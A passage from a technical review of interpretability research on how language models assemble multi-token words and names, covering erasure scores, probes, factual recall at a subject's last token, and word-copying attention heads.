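where $D_{\text{in}}$ and $D_{\text{out}}$ add up the drops at offsets −1 and −2 for every position in the sequence. $D_{\text{in}}$ covers the cases in which the token to be named lies inside the sequence, and $D_{\text{out}}$ those in which it lies before the start. Forgetting a token inside the sequence raises the score, and forgetting one outside lowers it. The term $\delta(q,0)$ adds credit when the last token forgets itself.

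Take "They were patrolling", split into [_They, _were, _pat, rolling]. The table scores the sequence [_pat, rolling] with invented probabilities.

| Position | Token to be named | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Drop | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rolling | rolling | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.70 | + |
| rolling | _pat | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.60 | + |
| rolling | _were | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 | − |
| _pat | _were | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | − |
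| _pat | _They | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | − |

The signed drops add up to 0.90, and dividing by $1 + 2 \times 2 = 5$ gives a score of 0.18. For "rolling" alone, "_pat" counts as outside, so the score is $(0.70 - 0.60 - 0.25)/3 = -0.05$. Keeping the two tokens together therefore gives the higher score.

The offsets only point backward, so the formula treats the two ends of a sequence differently. "Calgary" is split into [_Cal, g, ary]. The sequence [g, ary] gets a lower score because the hidden state at "ary" loses information about "_Cal", which is outside the sequence. The formula doesn't directly penalize [_Cal, g] for leaving out "ary". That sequence scores low only if the hidden state at "g", as a middle token, loses little information.

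### Scores above the ceiling

In a two-token word, only two of the five terms measure forgetting inside the word. Each can be at most 1, so together they can contribute at most $2/5 = 0.4$. In general, the ceiling for two or more tokens is $(2n-2)/(2n+1)$. Yet nine of the ten highest scores that Feucht and colleagues list for Llama-2 on Pile text are above it. These are the top five:

| Sequence | Tokens | Most that inner forgetting can give | Listed score |
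|---|---|---|---|
| lower case | 3 | 0.57 | 0.736 |
| storm | 2 | 0.40 | 0.716 |
| excursion | 4 | 0.67 | 0.713 |
| 72 equals signs | 8 | 0.82 | 0.713 |
| Mom | 3 | 0.57 | 0.707 |

If the lists follow the printed equations, the rest must come from outside tokens to which the probes assigned a higher probability at Layer 9 than at Layer 1. For "storm", the five terms must add up to $5 \times 0.716 = 3.58$. Inner forgetting contributes at most 2, so the three outside terms must add up to at least 1.58. The probabilities of those outside tokens must therefore have risen by more than 0.5 on average.

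Such a rise is plausible, because heads keep bringing in context after Layer 1. But it means that the score measures added context as well as erasure. At least 44% of the score for "storm" comes from the word gaining information about the text before it. That part of the score may still help to locate the start of a word, if first tokens typically gain information in this way.

### Reading out a vocabulary

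Feucht and colleagues used the score to cut documents into segments. Their algorithm scores every possible sequence in a document (125,250 sequences for 500 tokens) and sorts them from highest to lowest. It then goes down the list and accepts each sequence that doesn't overlap one it has already accepted. The list includes single tokens, so the segments cover the whole text. In a passage about the pianist Thelonious Monk, "dramatic" scored 0.582, "twists" 0.555, "low bass" 0.415 and ", and fast whole" 0.016.

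For the vocabulary, they segmented 500 documents, kept the multi-token segments that occurred more than once and averaged each one's scores.

| Model | Text | Sequences | Multi-token words or names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Wikipedia | 1,808 | 44.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | Pile | 1,658 | 29.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Wikipedia | 892 | 5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Pile | 819 | 3% |

The 44.9% is the sum of 30.6% for words and 14.3% for names. The true share is lower if single-word names like "Kuwait" are counted in both categories. The Llama-2 list includes "Mediterranean", "northernmost" and "North Dakota", but also "enn State" and "0 Women".

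For Llama-2 on Wikipedia, the method's recall was only 1.6% for both multi-token words and names, partly because words that occur only once can't make the list. Recall also depends heavily on using Layer 9 as the endpoint. With Layer 5, 13, 17 or 21 instead, it was only 0.2 to 0.3%, while precision hardly changed or rose slightly. The paper doesn't explain why recall is so much higher with Layer 9 than with the layers tested on either side.

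Llama-3's list is mostly longer phrases, such as "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding", and pieces of code. Feucht and colleagues suggest that a model with a vocabulary four times as large has less need to rebuild words and so stores bigger units. The list also includes "an unincorpor" and "order of the NK", which break off in the middle of a word. Llama-3's probes had about a quarter as many training examples per token, so some of the difference could come from poorer probes. Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell an unexpected unit from an error without a known list of the model's real units.

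### A footprint of word formation?

Feucht and colleagues propose that the drop is a sign that the model overwrites "Star" and "Wars" as it represents *Star Wars*. They add on their project page that the drop roughly coincides with the enrichment of names, in which a name's last token takes on facts about the person or thing named.

Feucht and colleagues changed nothing inside the model, so they can't show that forming a word causes the drop in token information or requires it. The timing also doesn't match closely. Busigin and Pinter, who worked with the same model, found that the last position has most of the information it needs for a two-token word by layer 2, while Feucht and colleagues describe the tokens as becoming less recoverable around layer 10. Information about the tokens might fade after the word has formed because the model no longer needs it, or because facts about a name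 displace it.

A good test would be to compare splits that a model rebuilds into a word with splits that it doesn't. If the drop is a sign of word formation, it should be clear in "ad|vanced", which Llama-2-7B rebuilds, and weaker in "advance|d", which it doesn't. Invented names would be another test, since Feucht and colleagues studied only subjects that the models knew.

### Deleted, re-encoded or misread

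A layer can delete information from the residual stream by adding the opposite vector, and some neurons in OPT models write vectors that point away from the token that activates them. But if detokenization succeeds, the information about the tokens can't be completely deleted. The tokenizer always splits "northeastern" into the same four tokens, so a vector that identifies the word also determines the tokens. A separate, readable record of each token can still disappear. Artificial splits are an exception because the same word can be split in different ways. A model given "po|or" or "poo|r" could represent "poor" perfectly without keeping any information about which pieces it received.

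In the patching experiments, a patch of the last position carries most of what distinguishes "po|or" from "err|or" by Layer 2, which is direct evidence that information about earlier tokens survives. Llama-2-7B can also write out most split words from a single vector. It does this best with vectors from layers 5 to 7, which are within the range over which the erasure score measures forgetting. This doesn't show that the vector stores the pieces separately, because the model might have memorized the spelling and only need the vector to identify the word.

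Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under standard conditions, two different prompts almost never produce the same vector at the last token, and that training doesn't change this. In about five billion comparisons between prompts, they found no identical vectors in any model they tested, including Llama-3.1-8B. They conclude that when a probe fails, it isn't because the information is missing.

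The theorem is about exact equality, though, and two vectors can differ by too little for any later layer to use the information. Their method for recovering a prompt also needs the vectors at every position, because it works out each token from the vector at that token's own position, given all the tokens before it. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search of this kind on the last layer of GPT-2 and recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token prompts exactly. These results show that the current token survives, but they don't test whether anyone can recover "_pat" from the vector at "rolling" alone.

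A linear probe could miss information that is still there. Suppose that by Layer 9 the model represents each word by its own direction, unrelated to the directions for its tokens. A linear probe could learn that the "patrolling" direction means "_pat" came before, but only if "patrolling" occurred in the probe's training text. The median test sequence occurred there zero times. Re-encoding would therefore look like erasure to the probe, even though Feucht and colleagues offer that count as reassurance.

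A probe can fail even if the information about the token is intact. Suppose the previous-token probe gives "_pat" a score of 5 and the only other plausible token a score of 1, so that "_pat" has a probability of 0.98. If the layers then add a vector for the whole word that happens to raise the other token's score to 6, the probability of "_pat" falls to 0.27, even though the part of the stream that encodes it hasn't changed. A probe trained at the ends of words could learn to correct for the added vector, but a probe trained on ordinary tokens is unlikely to.

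New probes, trained only on the last tokens of split words, would separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Words that also occur in the probe's training text | New words |
|---|---|---|
| The model deletes the tokens | Fails | Fails |
| The model re-encodes them as a whole word | Succeeds | Fails |
| The tokens remain, but the old probe misreads them | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The new words would have to be made up of tokens that appeared in the probe's training words. Otherwise, the probe would fail on them whichever explanation was correct.

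### Evidence from later studies

Nobody seems to have run this test, and the comparison between last tokens and other tokens still comes from only two Llama models. Several later studies are indirectly relevant.

The strongest evidence against deletion comes from Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. They trained linear probes to identify the current token at each layer of several models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle of the network, then partly recovered before falling again near the end. Later layers can't get the current token from an earlier position, because earlier positions don't have access to it. So unless the token was predictable or a repeat, the information recovered in later layers must have stayed in the vector through the middle layers,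 in a form the probes couldn't decode. Rizwan and colleagues call the middle layers a "transient re-encoding regime". They tested tokens in general, not specifically the last tokens of split words. The argument also doesn't extend to the previous token, because later heads can copy it again from its own position.

If the information moved into a nonlinear form, a nonlinear probe should find it. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) compared linear and nonlinear probes in 25 models, using the last token of each split word. The probes predicted the word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". Linear accuracy started at 80 to 100% in English and declined with depth, and the nonlinear probes did only slightly better. A control with random labels showed that some of their advantage came from memorization. These results are weak evidence against the models storing much of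 the information in nonlinear form, but the nonlinear probes had just 64 hidden units, which limits their ability to tell thousands of words apart.

Spelling remains readable to some extent. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed the token representations of 16 models, testing on words that weren't in the probes' training data. In every model, the probes identified the first and last letters better than baselines based only on simple properties of the word, such as its length. About 70% of this advantage was already present in the token embeddings. The researchers chose the best layer for each probe and didn't analyse split words separately from single-token words, so the results show that the models hold a general record of spelling, but not that it survives at the end of a split word.

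Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the model's own weights instead of training a probe. They took 80 heads of Llama-2-7B that copy text token by token, summed the matrices that determine what each head copies, and applied the sum to the vectors at the last tokens of words. Arithmetic on written forms, such as "coding" − "code" + "dance" = "dancing", generally worked better with the transformed vectors than with the raw ones. The last token therefore keeps information about a word's written form in directions that these heads can read, at least for the words tested, which were mostly common.

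The model also loses little if information about the separate tokens fades at the last position, because each token still has its own position. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that token-copying heads attend to the token they are about to copy, as when the model repeats "windowpane" one token at a time. Other heads attend to the end of the word and raise the probability of tokens further ahead. The vector at the last token therefore contains enough information for the model to produce later tokens of the word, whether or not a linear probe can identify them.

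## Names, fixed phrases and how later layers use the result

The tokenizer splits a name such as "Star Wars" or "Michael Jordan" into several tokens, just as it splits "northeastern". Experiments on athletes' names suggest that early attention heads combine information from these tokens in much the same way. The MLP layers must also supply facts about the person, because those facts don't follow from the tokens of the name.

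### How names differ from split words

Each token of "Michael Jordan" is a word with its own uses, and "Jordan" is also a country. The model therefore has to combine each token with its neighbor and set aside the token's usual meaning. This is common in names and occasionally happens within words, as with "rolling" in "patrolling".

A name can also belong to several people, and the text that identifies the right one may come after it. In "Jordan published a paper on statistics", a left-to-right model processing "Jordan" can't yet use the rest of the sentence. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) addressed this by giving such models each sentence twice and taking the name's vector from the second copy.

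Recognizing a name is different from recalling facts about the person or thing it names. A model could represent "Michael Jordan" as one unit, and copy it correctly, without making "basketball" available at that position. Experiments that score a model's answers to factual questions test both abilities at once.

Fixed phrases raise the first two problems more than the third. On their project page, Feucht and colleagues group idioms such as "break a leg" with names and words, because their meanings don't follow from their parts. The evidence on phrases is more limited, though. The neurons that respond to compounds such as "social security" are only correlational evidence. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of idioms by Haviv and colleagues in which early MLP layers were crucial for memorized predictions.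 That result concerns how a model finishes an idiom, which may differ from how it represents one it has just read.

### The last token of a subject

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the internal vectors that matter most when GPT-2 XL completes a statement such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They ran the model normally, then again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector from the normal run.

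Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at the subject's last token, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored only MLP outputs at that token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

They then restored vectors at the same token while holding that token's MLP outputs at their noisy values. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring one in the higher layers worked almost as well as before. So the early vectors had their effect through the MLP layers that followed.

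This is causal evidence that the last token of a subject matters, but it doesn't separate assembling the name from recalling the fact, because the noise disrupts both. The timing doesn't separate them either. In Busigin and Pinter's experiments, this model took until layer 17 to assemble four-token words, so at layer 15 it could still be assembling some of the longer names.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated the procedure on four models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. It again found an early site at the subject's last token, where MLP layers mattered most. These models typically let every position attend to later tokens, so the first token of a name could in principle collect information from the rest. The last token's importance therefore may not depend entirely on the attention mask.

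### How facts accumulate there

Geva and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, on about 1,200 statements each that the model completed correctly, to find out what the vector at the last token contains. They first blocked the final position of the prompt from attending to the subject in a window of neighboring layers, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. They used a window because blocking a single layer could miss the effect, since information might already have crossed in an earlier one.

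Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt, which states what is being asked, reduced it by 35 to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Information can therefore build up at the subject's position over many layers before attention moves it to the final position.

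Geva and colleagues measured this accumulation with the logit lens. At each layer, they took the 50 top-scoring tokens for the vector at the subject's last token and calculated what share appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words and word fragments. They call this share the attributes rate. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in a late layer of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark".

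The attributes rate at the subject's last token rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the rate at the subject's first token or at the end of the prompt. The token embeddings alone can't explain this. Even the best-scoring embedding among a subject's tokens averaged only 19.3% in GPT-2 XL and 28.6% in GPT-J, and the average of a subject's token embeddings scored 4.1% and 11.5%.

Part of the rise could come from the method, since the logit lens is less accurate in early layers, but Geva and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain the whole trend. The rate also counts related words, not facts, so a vector could score well for "Iron Man" by promoting "comics" and "armor" without specifying who created the character.

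To find the source of these attributes, the team set either the MLP outputs or the attention outputs at the last token to zero for ten consecutive layers. Removing the early MLP outputs cut the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL by about 88%, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

The small effect of attention is surprising if the model has to assemble the name first. Heads outside the ten-layer window may fetch the missing tokens, since GPT-2 XL keeps attending to the first token of a split word for several layers. Or the last token alone may be enough, since it often suggests many related words, especially when it is a distinctive surname. A stricter test would measure something that depends on the whole name.

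### Athletes and their sports

Google DeepMind's *Fact Finding* series tested Pythia 2.8B on 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. Each prompt began with an example about Tiger Woods and golf, and the model then had to name an athlete's sport. For most athletes, the last token of the surname isn't enough to determine the answer.

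The team then simplified the model step by step to see how much of it the task required. The simplified version has three stages:

| Stage | Part of the model | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Attention in Layers 0 and 1 | Brings the name's tokens to its last token |
| Lookup | MLP layers 2 to 6 | Turns the gathered tokens into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport |
| Reading | Mainly head 20 in Layer 16 | Copies the sport to the end of the prompt |

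For the last stage, the team replaced everything from Layer 16 onward with a linear classifier. They computed the classifier's weights from those of head 20 and the unembedding, so they didn't have to train a probe. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. The 100% reflects how the team chose the athletes. The same classifier already identified the sport with about 90% accuracy by Layer 6.

The lookup also happens when the text doesn't require it. The classifier lost little accuracy when the model received only an athlete's name after the start-of-text marker. Words before a name have little effect on its representation in these layers. Google DeepMind also found that putting "Mr" before "Michael Jordan" barely changed the residual stream, which is consistent with its finding that early layers depend mostly on nearby tokens.

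### Are gathering and lookup separate?

Replacing all attention outputs from Layer 2 onward with their averages reduced accuracy only slightly, but removing the attention in Layer 0 or Layer 1 made accuracy collapse. This suggests that the model gathers the name's tokens before it looks up facts, since attention at the name would matter throughout the lookup if the model did both at the same time.

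The table shows the results of combining the simplifications. For every row, the team used the linear classifier and left out both the prompt before the name and the attention from Layer 2 onward.

| Further change | Accuracy after Layer 6 | Accuracy after Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 94% |
| Layer 1 MLP output replaced with its average | 81% | 90% |

For two-token names, the team simplified the gathering stage further. It fixed the attention weights at their averages and again replaced the Layer 1 MLP output. The input to Layer 2 was then just the sum of a vector for the first name, a vector for the surname and a constant. The model still performed reasonably well, even though this sum contains nothing specific to the pair. In effect, the residual stream can hold the two names separately until the MLP layers combine them.

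This supports an imperfect separation between gathering the tokens and processing them. The embedding of a surname can already hint at a sport, so Google DeepMind claims only that much of the accuracy beyond such a guess comes after the tokens have been gathered. The selection may also have included some athletes whose sport the model guessed by luck. If the model had guessed at random for 1,000 unknown players, it would have been right for about 333, although the 50% threshold should have removed many of these.

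The gathering step resembles the one for split words, but the Layer 1 MLP seems less important here than in Llama-2-7B. Pythia's parallel layers probably explain some of the difference, since its Layer 1 MLP can't use what attention brings in at that layer.

The sport is sometimes available before the last token of a name. Head 20 sometimes attended to the next-to-last token, and the team suspects that the model had already identified some athletes by then, for instance after four tokens of a five-token name.

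### Does the model identify the person first?

The three-stage account does not explain how MLP layers 2 to 6 get from "Michael" and "Jordan" to "basketball". Google DeepMind tested two hypotheses. The first is that individual neurons recognize a name from its tokens and directly add every known fact about the person. Each neuron may respond to several names, so this would be a form of superposition.

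Experimental results count against it. Cutting the connections between the MLP layers harmed performance, especially those leading from Layer 2, so later layers must use what earlier ones computed. The team also removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. If the same neurons supplied all the facts, a neuron that mattered for one should have mattered for the others, but the effects were almost uncorrelated across facts, except for two facts that were both years.

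The third result used the non-linear excess, which measures how much a neuron responds to a combination beyond the separate effects of its parts. For neurons that directly influenced the sport, typically about 23% of the excess arose in the neuron's own activation function. The rest was already in the neuron's input, so earlier layers had done much of the combining.

The second hypothesis is that the first few MLP layers give each name its own direction in the residual stream, nearly at right angles to those of other names, and later layers map that direction to facts. The team calls this "hash and lookup", after the computing technique of turning similar inputs into unrelated codes.

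The first step would solve a problem with sums. Suppose a neuron for basketball players gives each token a score $s$ and is active when the total exceeds a threshold $\theta$. If it responds to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, then

$$s(\text{Michael}) + s(\text{Jordan}) + s(\text{Tim}) + s(\text{Duncan}) > 2\theta.$$

The swapped names "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" use the same four scores, so at least one of those names must also exceed the threshold. If every full name has its own direction, a neuron can respond to "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" without responding to either swapped name.

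In its strict form, this hypothesis predicts that a probe can't recover an athlete's sport from the residual stream during the first step. Instead, probe accuracy rose fairly smoothly across layers, with a larger increase between Layers 4 and 5. The MLP layers also produced larger outputs for known athletes than for made-up combinations of the same first names and surnames. The early layers therefore do more than assign arbitrary codes.

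A weaker version may still be right, and the team thinks the evidence broadly favors a partial version, though it is very hard to test decisively. The residual stream became less like a sum of separate tokens with depth. It was about 30% of the way to fully non-additive after Layer 2 and about 50% after Layer 6. In these experiments, the model had already begun to recall the sport by the layer where it finished identifying the person.

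### Why the neurons remain unexplained

The team did find one neuron with a recognizable role. Neuron 6045 in Layer 5 was more active for baseball players than for other athletes, with an AUROC of 0.89. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responded to "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links" and to "goal" in "goalkeeping".

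The neuron amplifies a baseball signal produced by earlier layers. After the team removed the most obvious parts of that signal from the neuron's input weights, the AUROC was still 0.83, so amplification probably isn't its only role. Most of the computation is spread over many neurons, and the team says it mostly failed at its larger goal of explaining how the five MLP layers work together.

The task itself may partly explain this. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help anyone work out that George Brett plays baseball. A model has to memorize each pair separately, so there may be no simple rule for researchers to find in its neurons.

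### "Diana, Princess of Wales" across the layers

Patchscopes shows the intermediate stages without depending on a single fact. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the vector at the last token of a name in Vicuna 13B, a chat model based on Llama, and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed another prompt. That prompt listed a few names with short descriptions and ended with a placeholder for the model to describe. The table shows the results for "Diana, Princess of Wales", with layers counted from one, as in the paper.

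| Layer | What the model described |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title held by queens |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana, with her dates, marriage and humanitarian work |

The descriptions cover more of the name at deeper layers, starting from its end. The model first describes Wales, then the title, and finally the person. For "Alexander the Great", it describes Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander.

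The earlier descriptions may not be interpretations the model formed while reading the name. An incomplete vector for "the Great" may lead the second run to continue with a familiar phrase. The description at layer 6 also doesn't show that the vector already contained Diana's dates, because later layers of the second run could have supplied them. The experiment is therefore better evidence of when the model combines the parts of the name than of when it retrieves the facts.

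Ghandeharioun and colleagues repeated the test with the 200 most popular and 200 least popular subjects in PopQA, a set of factual questions. They compared each description with one from Wikipedia. The overlap increased over the first five layers and then slowly declined, and it was much lower for the rare subjects. The decline may come from the method, because when the vector enters at a later layer, the rest of the text can still attend to the placeholder in the earlier layers.

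In another experiment, the researchers tested for particular facts by inserting a company's last-token vector into a GPT-J prompt about the company's chief executive. The model named the right person in 47.8% of cases on average across layers, compared with 5.0% for a linear probe. The model can thus produce a fact from a vector even when a linear probe can't read the fact from it, possibly because the model looks up the fact only after the vector is inserted.

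### How much of the name one vector holds

In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) ran a simpler test of whether a model can write out a name from the vector at the name's last token, without having to recall anything else. For each layer of several Pythia and Phi models, they trained one extra input vector to prompt the model to write the name, and left the model unchanged.

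The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names in a set of news articles exactly, with the most success from the middle layers. About 13% of the names were single tokens under Pythia's tokenizer. If the models got all of those right, their success rate for multi-token names was about 60%.

One model's score rose from 64% to 93% when it could also see the original text. Morand and colleagues conclude that the last token generally doesn't store the entire name. This fits the idea that a model can leave the exact tokens at their own positions and copy them when needed. But exact matching is a strict measure of identity, since an answer of "New York City" counted as wrong if the text had "NYC".

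As a control, Morand and colleagues trained the same procedure on random three-token sequences from the text, each ending at the end of a word. The success rate was 9%, and only 19% when the model could see the text. They take this as evidence of mechanisms specific to names, but names may also be easier to guess, since "Tower" suggests "Eiffel" more strongly than the last of three arbitrary tokens suggests the other two. Frequent sequences that aren't names, such as "as well as", would make a better control. They did find that a name's frequency in training text mattered more than its number of tokens.

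### Single neurons for well-known names

More recent work suggests that some names have a much more compact representation than the athletes did. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched seven models for neurons that respond consistently to one person or place. They used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", measured every MLP neuron at the last token of the name, and scored it by

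$$S = \frac{\bar z^{\,2}}{\text{std}(z)},$$

where $z$ is the neuron's activation relative to its usual range. The score is high when a neuron's response is strong and varies little between prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in Layers 0 to 5 for 99% of 200 popular names.

Since the procedure always returns a top neuron, the interventions are more informative. Multiplying the activation of the neuron for Barack Obama by −3 reduced a normalized score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. The effect was similarly selective for 131 of the 200 neurons. However, multiplying by a negative number adds the opposite vector rather than only removing the neuron's output, so it could suppress a fact even if the model could recall it without that neuron.

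The researchers also tested whether one neuron could stand in for a name. In questions such as "Who is the spouse of X?", they gave X an average vector for all the names and then activated the neuron for one of them. The first token of the right answer was among the model's five most likely tokens in 63.3% of 109 questions, compared with 1.8% when they activated the wrong neuron. The test covered only neurons that had passed the first test and questions that the model could answer when given the name. They also chose the strength of the activation separately for each name, which may have inflated the result.

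Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same top neuron, and Yona and colleagues report similar results for "FBI" and for "Paris" in several languages. These neurons seem to respond more to the person or thing named than to a fixed sequence of tokens.

The results for athletes were quite different, since none of the neurons tested in Pythia's MLP layers 2 to 6 seemed to supply all the facts about Michael Jordan. Differences between the models may explain this, as Yona and colleagues found much weaker causal effects outside Qwen2.5-7B. The most popular names may also get dedicated neurons that lesser-known ones don't. Even in Qwen, a neuron that gives access to facts doesn't necessarily store them, because later layers could look them up once the model has identified the person.

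### Heads that retrieve a fact

The model has to bring one particular fact to the end of the prompt, out of all the information available at the subject's name. Geva and colleagues measured how often an attention layer's output at that final position pointed most strongly to the word the model went on to predict. In GPT-2 XL, this happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of the statements, but for only 30.2% when they blocked attention to the name.

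At the layers where this happened, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the vector at the subject's last token. The heads raised it to first place, so they do more than pass on the most prominent word. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of a single head linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer. Some facts therefore seem to be stored partly in the heads that retrieve them, so the MLP layers at the name don't have to supply everything.

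Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, also found that recall relies on several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up, rather than on a single lookup followed by a single retrieval. An intervention that blocks one mechanism may therefore understate its importance, because the others can still favor the correct answer.

### Heads that copy whole words

Copying tasks let researchers study how later layers use a name without requiring the model to recall facts. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht and colleagues distinguished the heads that copy whole words from those that copy token by token. They used activation patching to find the whole-word heads.

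Researchers gave the model random tokens followed by a name or word such as "waxwing", split into [w, ax, wing]. After a line break, the same random tokens appeared again, followed by "w". In a second prompt, they replaced everything before the line break, so there was nothing to copy. They then moved the output of one head from the first prompt to the second, at the position just before the final "w", and measured the change in the probability of "ax". A head that carried only the next token would raise the probability of "w" but not of "ax".

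Feucht and colleagues ranked the heads of four models this way, using 1,024 subjects of factual statements. As a check, they measured how strongly the heads promoted later tokens in random sequences. Those effects were at most a third as large, so the heads seem to carry meaningful units and not just lists of tokens.

They then replaced the outputs of the highest-ranked heads with averages and gave the model lists of ten words to copy or translate. The results for Llama-2-7B show a clear division of labor:

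| Task | Without whole-word heads | Without token-by-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Unaffected | Fails |
| Copying English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Accuracy drops | Unaffected |

Either kind of head is enough to copy English words, so removing one kind does no damage. With 32 token-by-token heads removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat. After the same kind of change, Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as a more compact equivalent. Results for Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B were similar to those for Llama-2-7B, but removing token-by-token heads from Pythia-6.9B had less clear effects.

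The whole-word heads carry meaning in a form that doesn't depend on the language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 such heads while Llama-2-7B translated the word for "child" from Spanish to Italian. When they inserted these outputs into a run translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese, the model wrote the Chinese word for "child".

Feucht and colleagues selected these heads using the subjects of factual statements, yet removing them also harmed the translation of everyday words. The harm was weaker for words that were single tokens. Later layers therefore seem to use some of the same heads for names, multi-token words and single-token words, as we would expect if detokenization put all three into a similar form.

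The experiments don't show that the last token supplies everything these heads copy. The heads can spread their attention across a whole name, and an earlier piece may be enough when the rest is predictable (for example, "window|p" for "windowpane").
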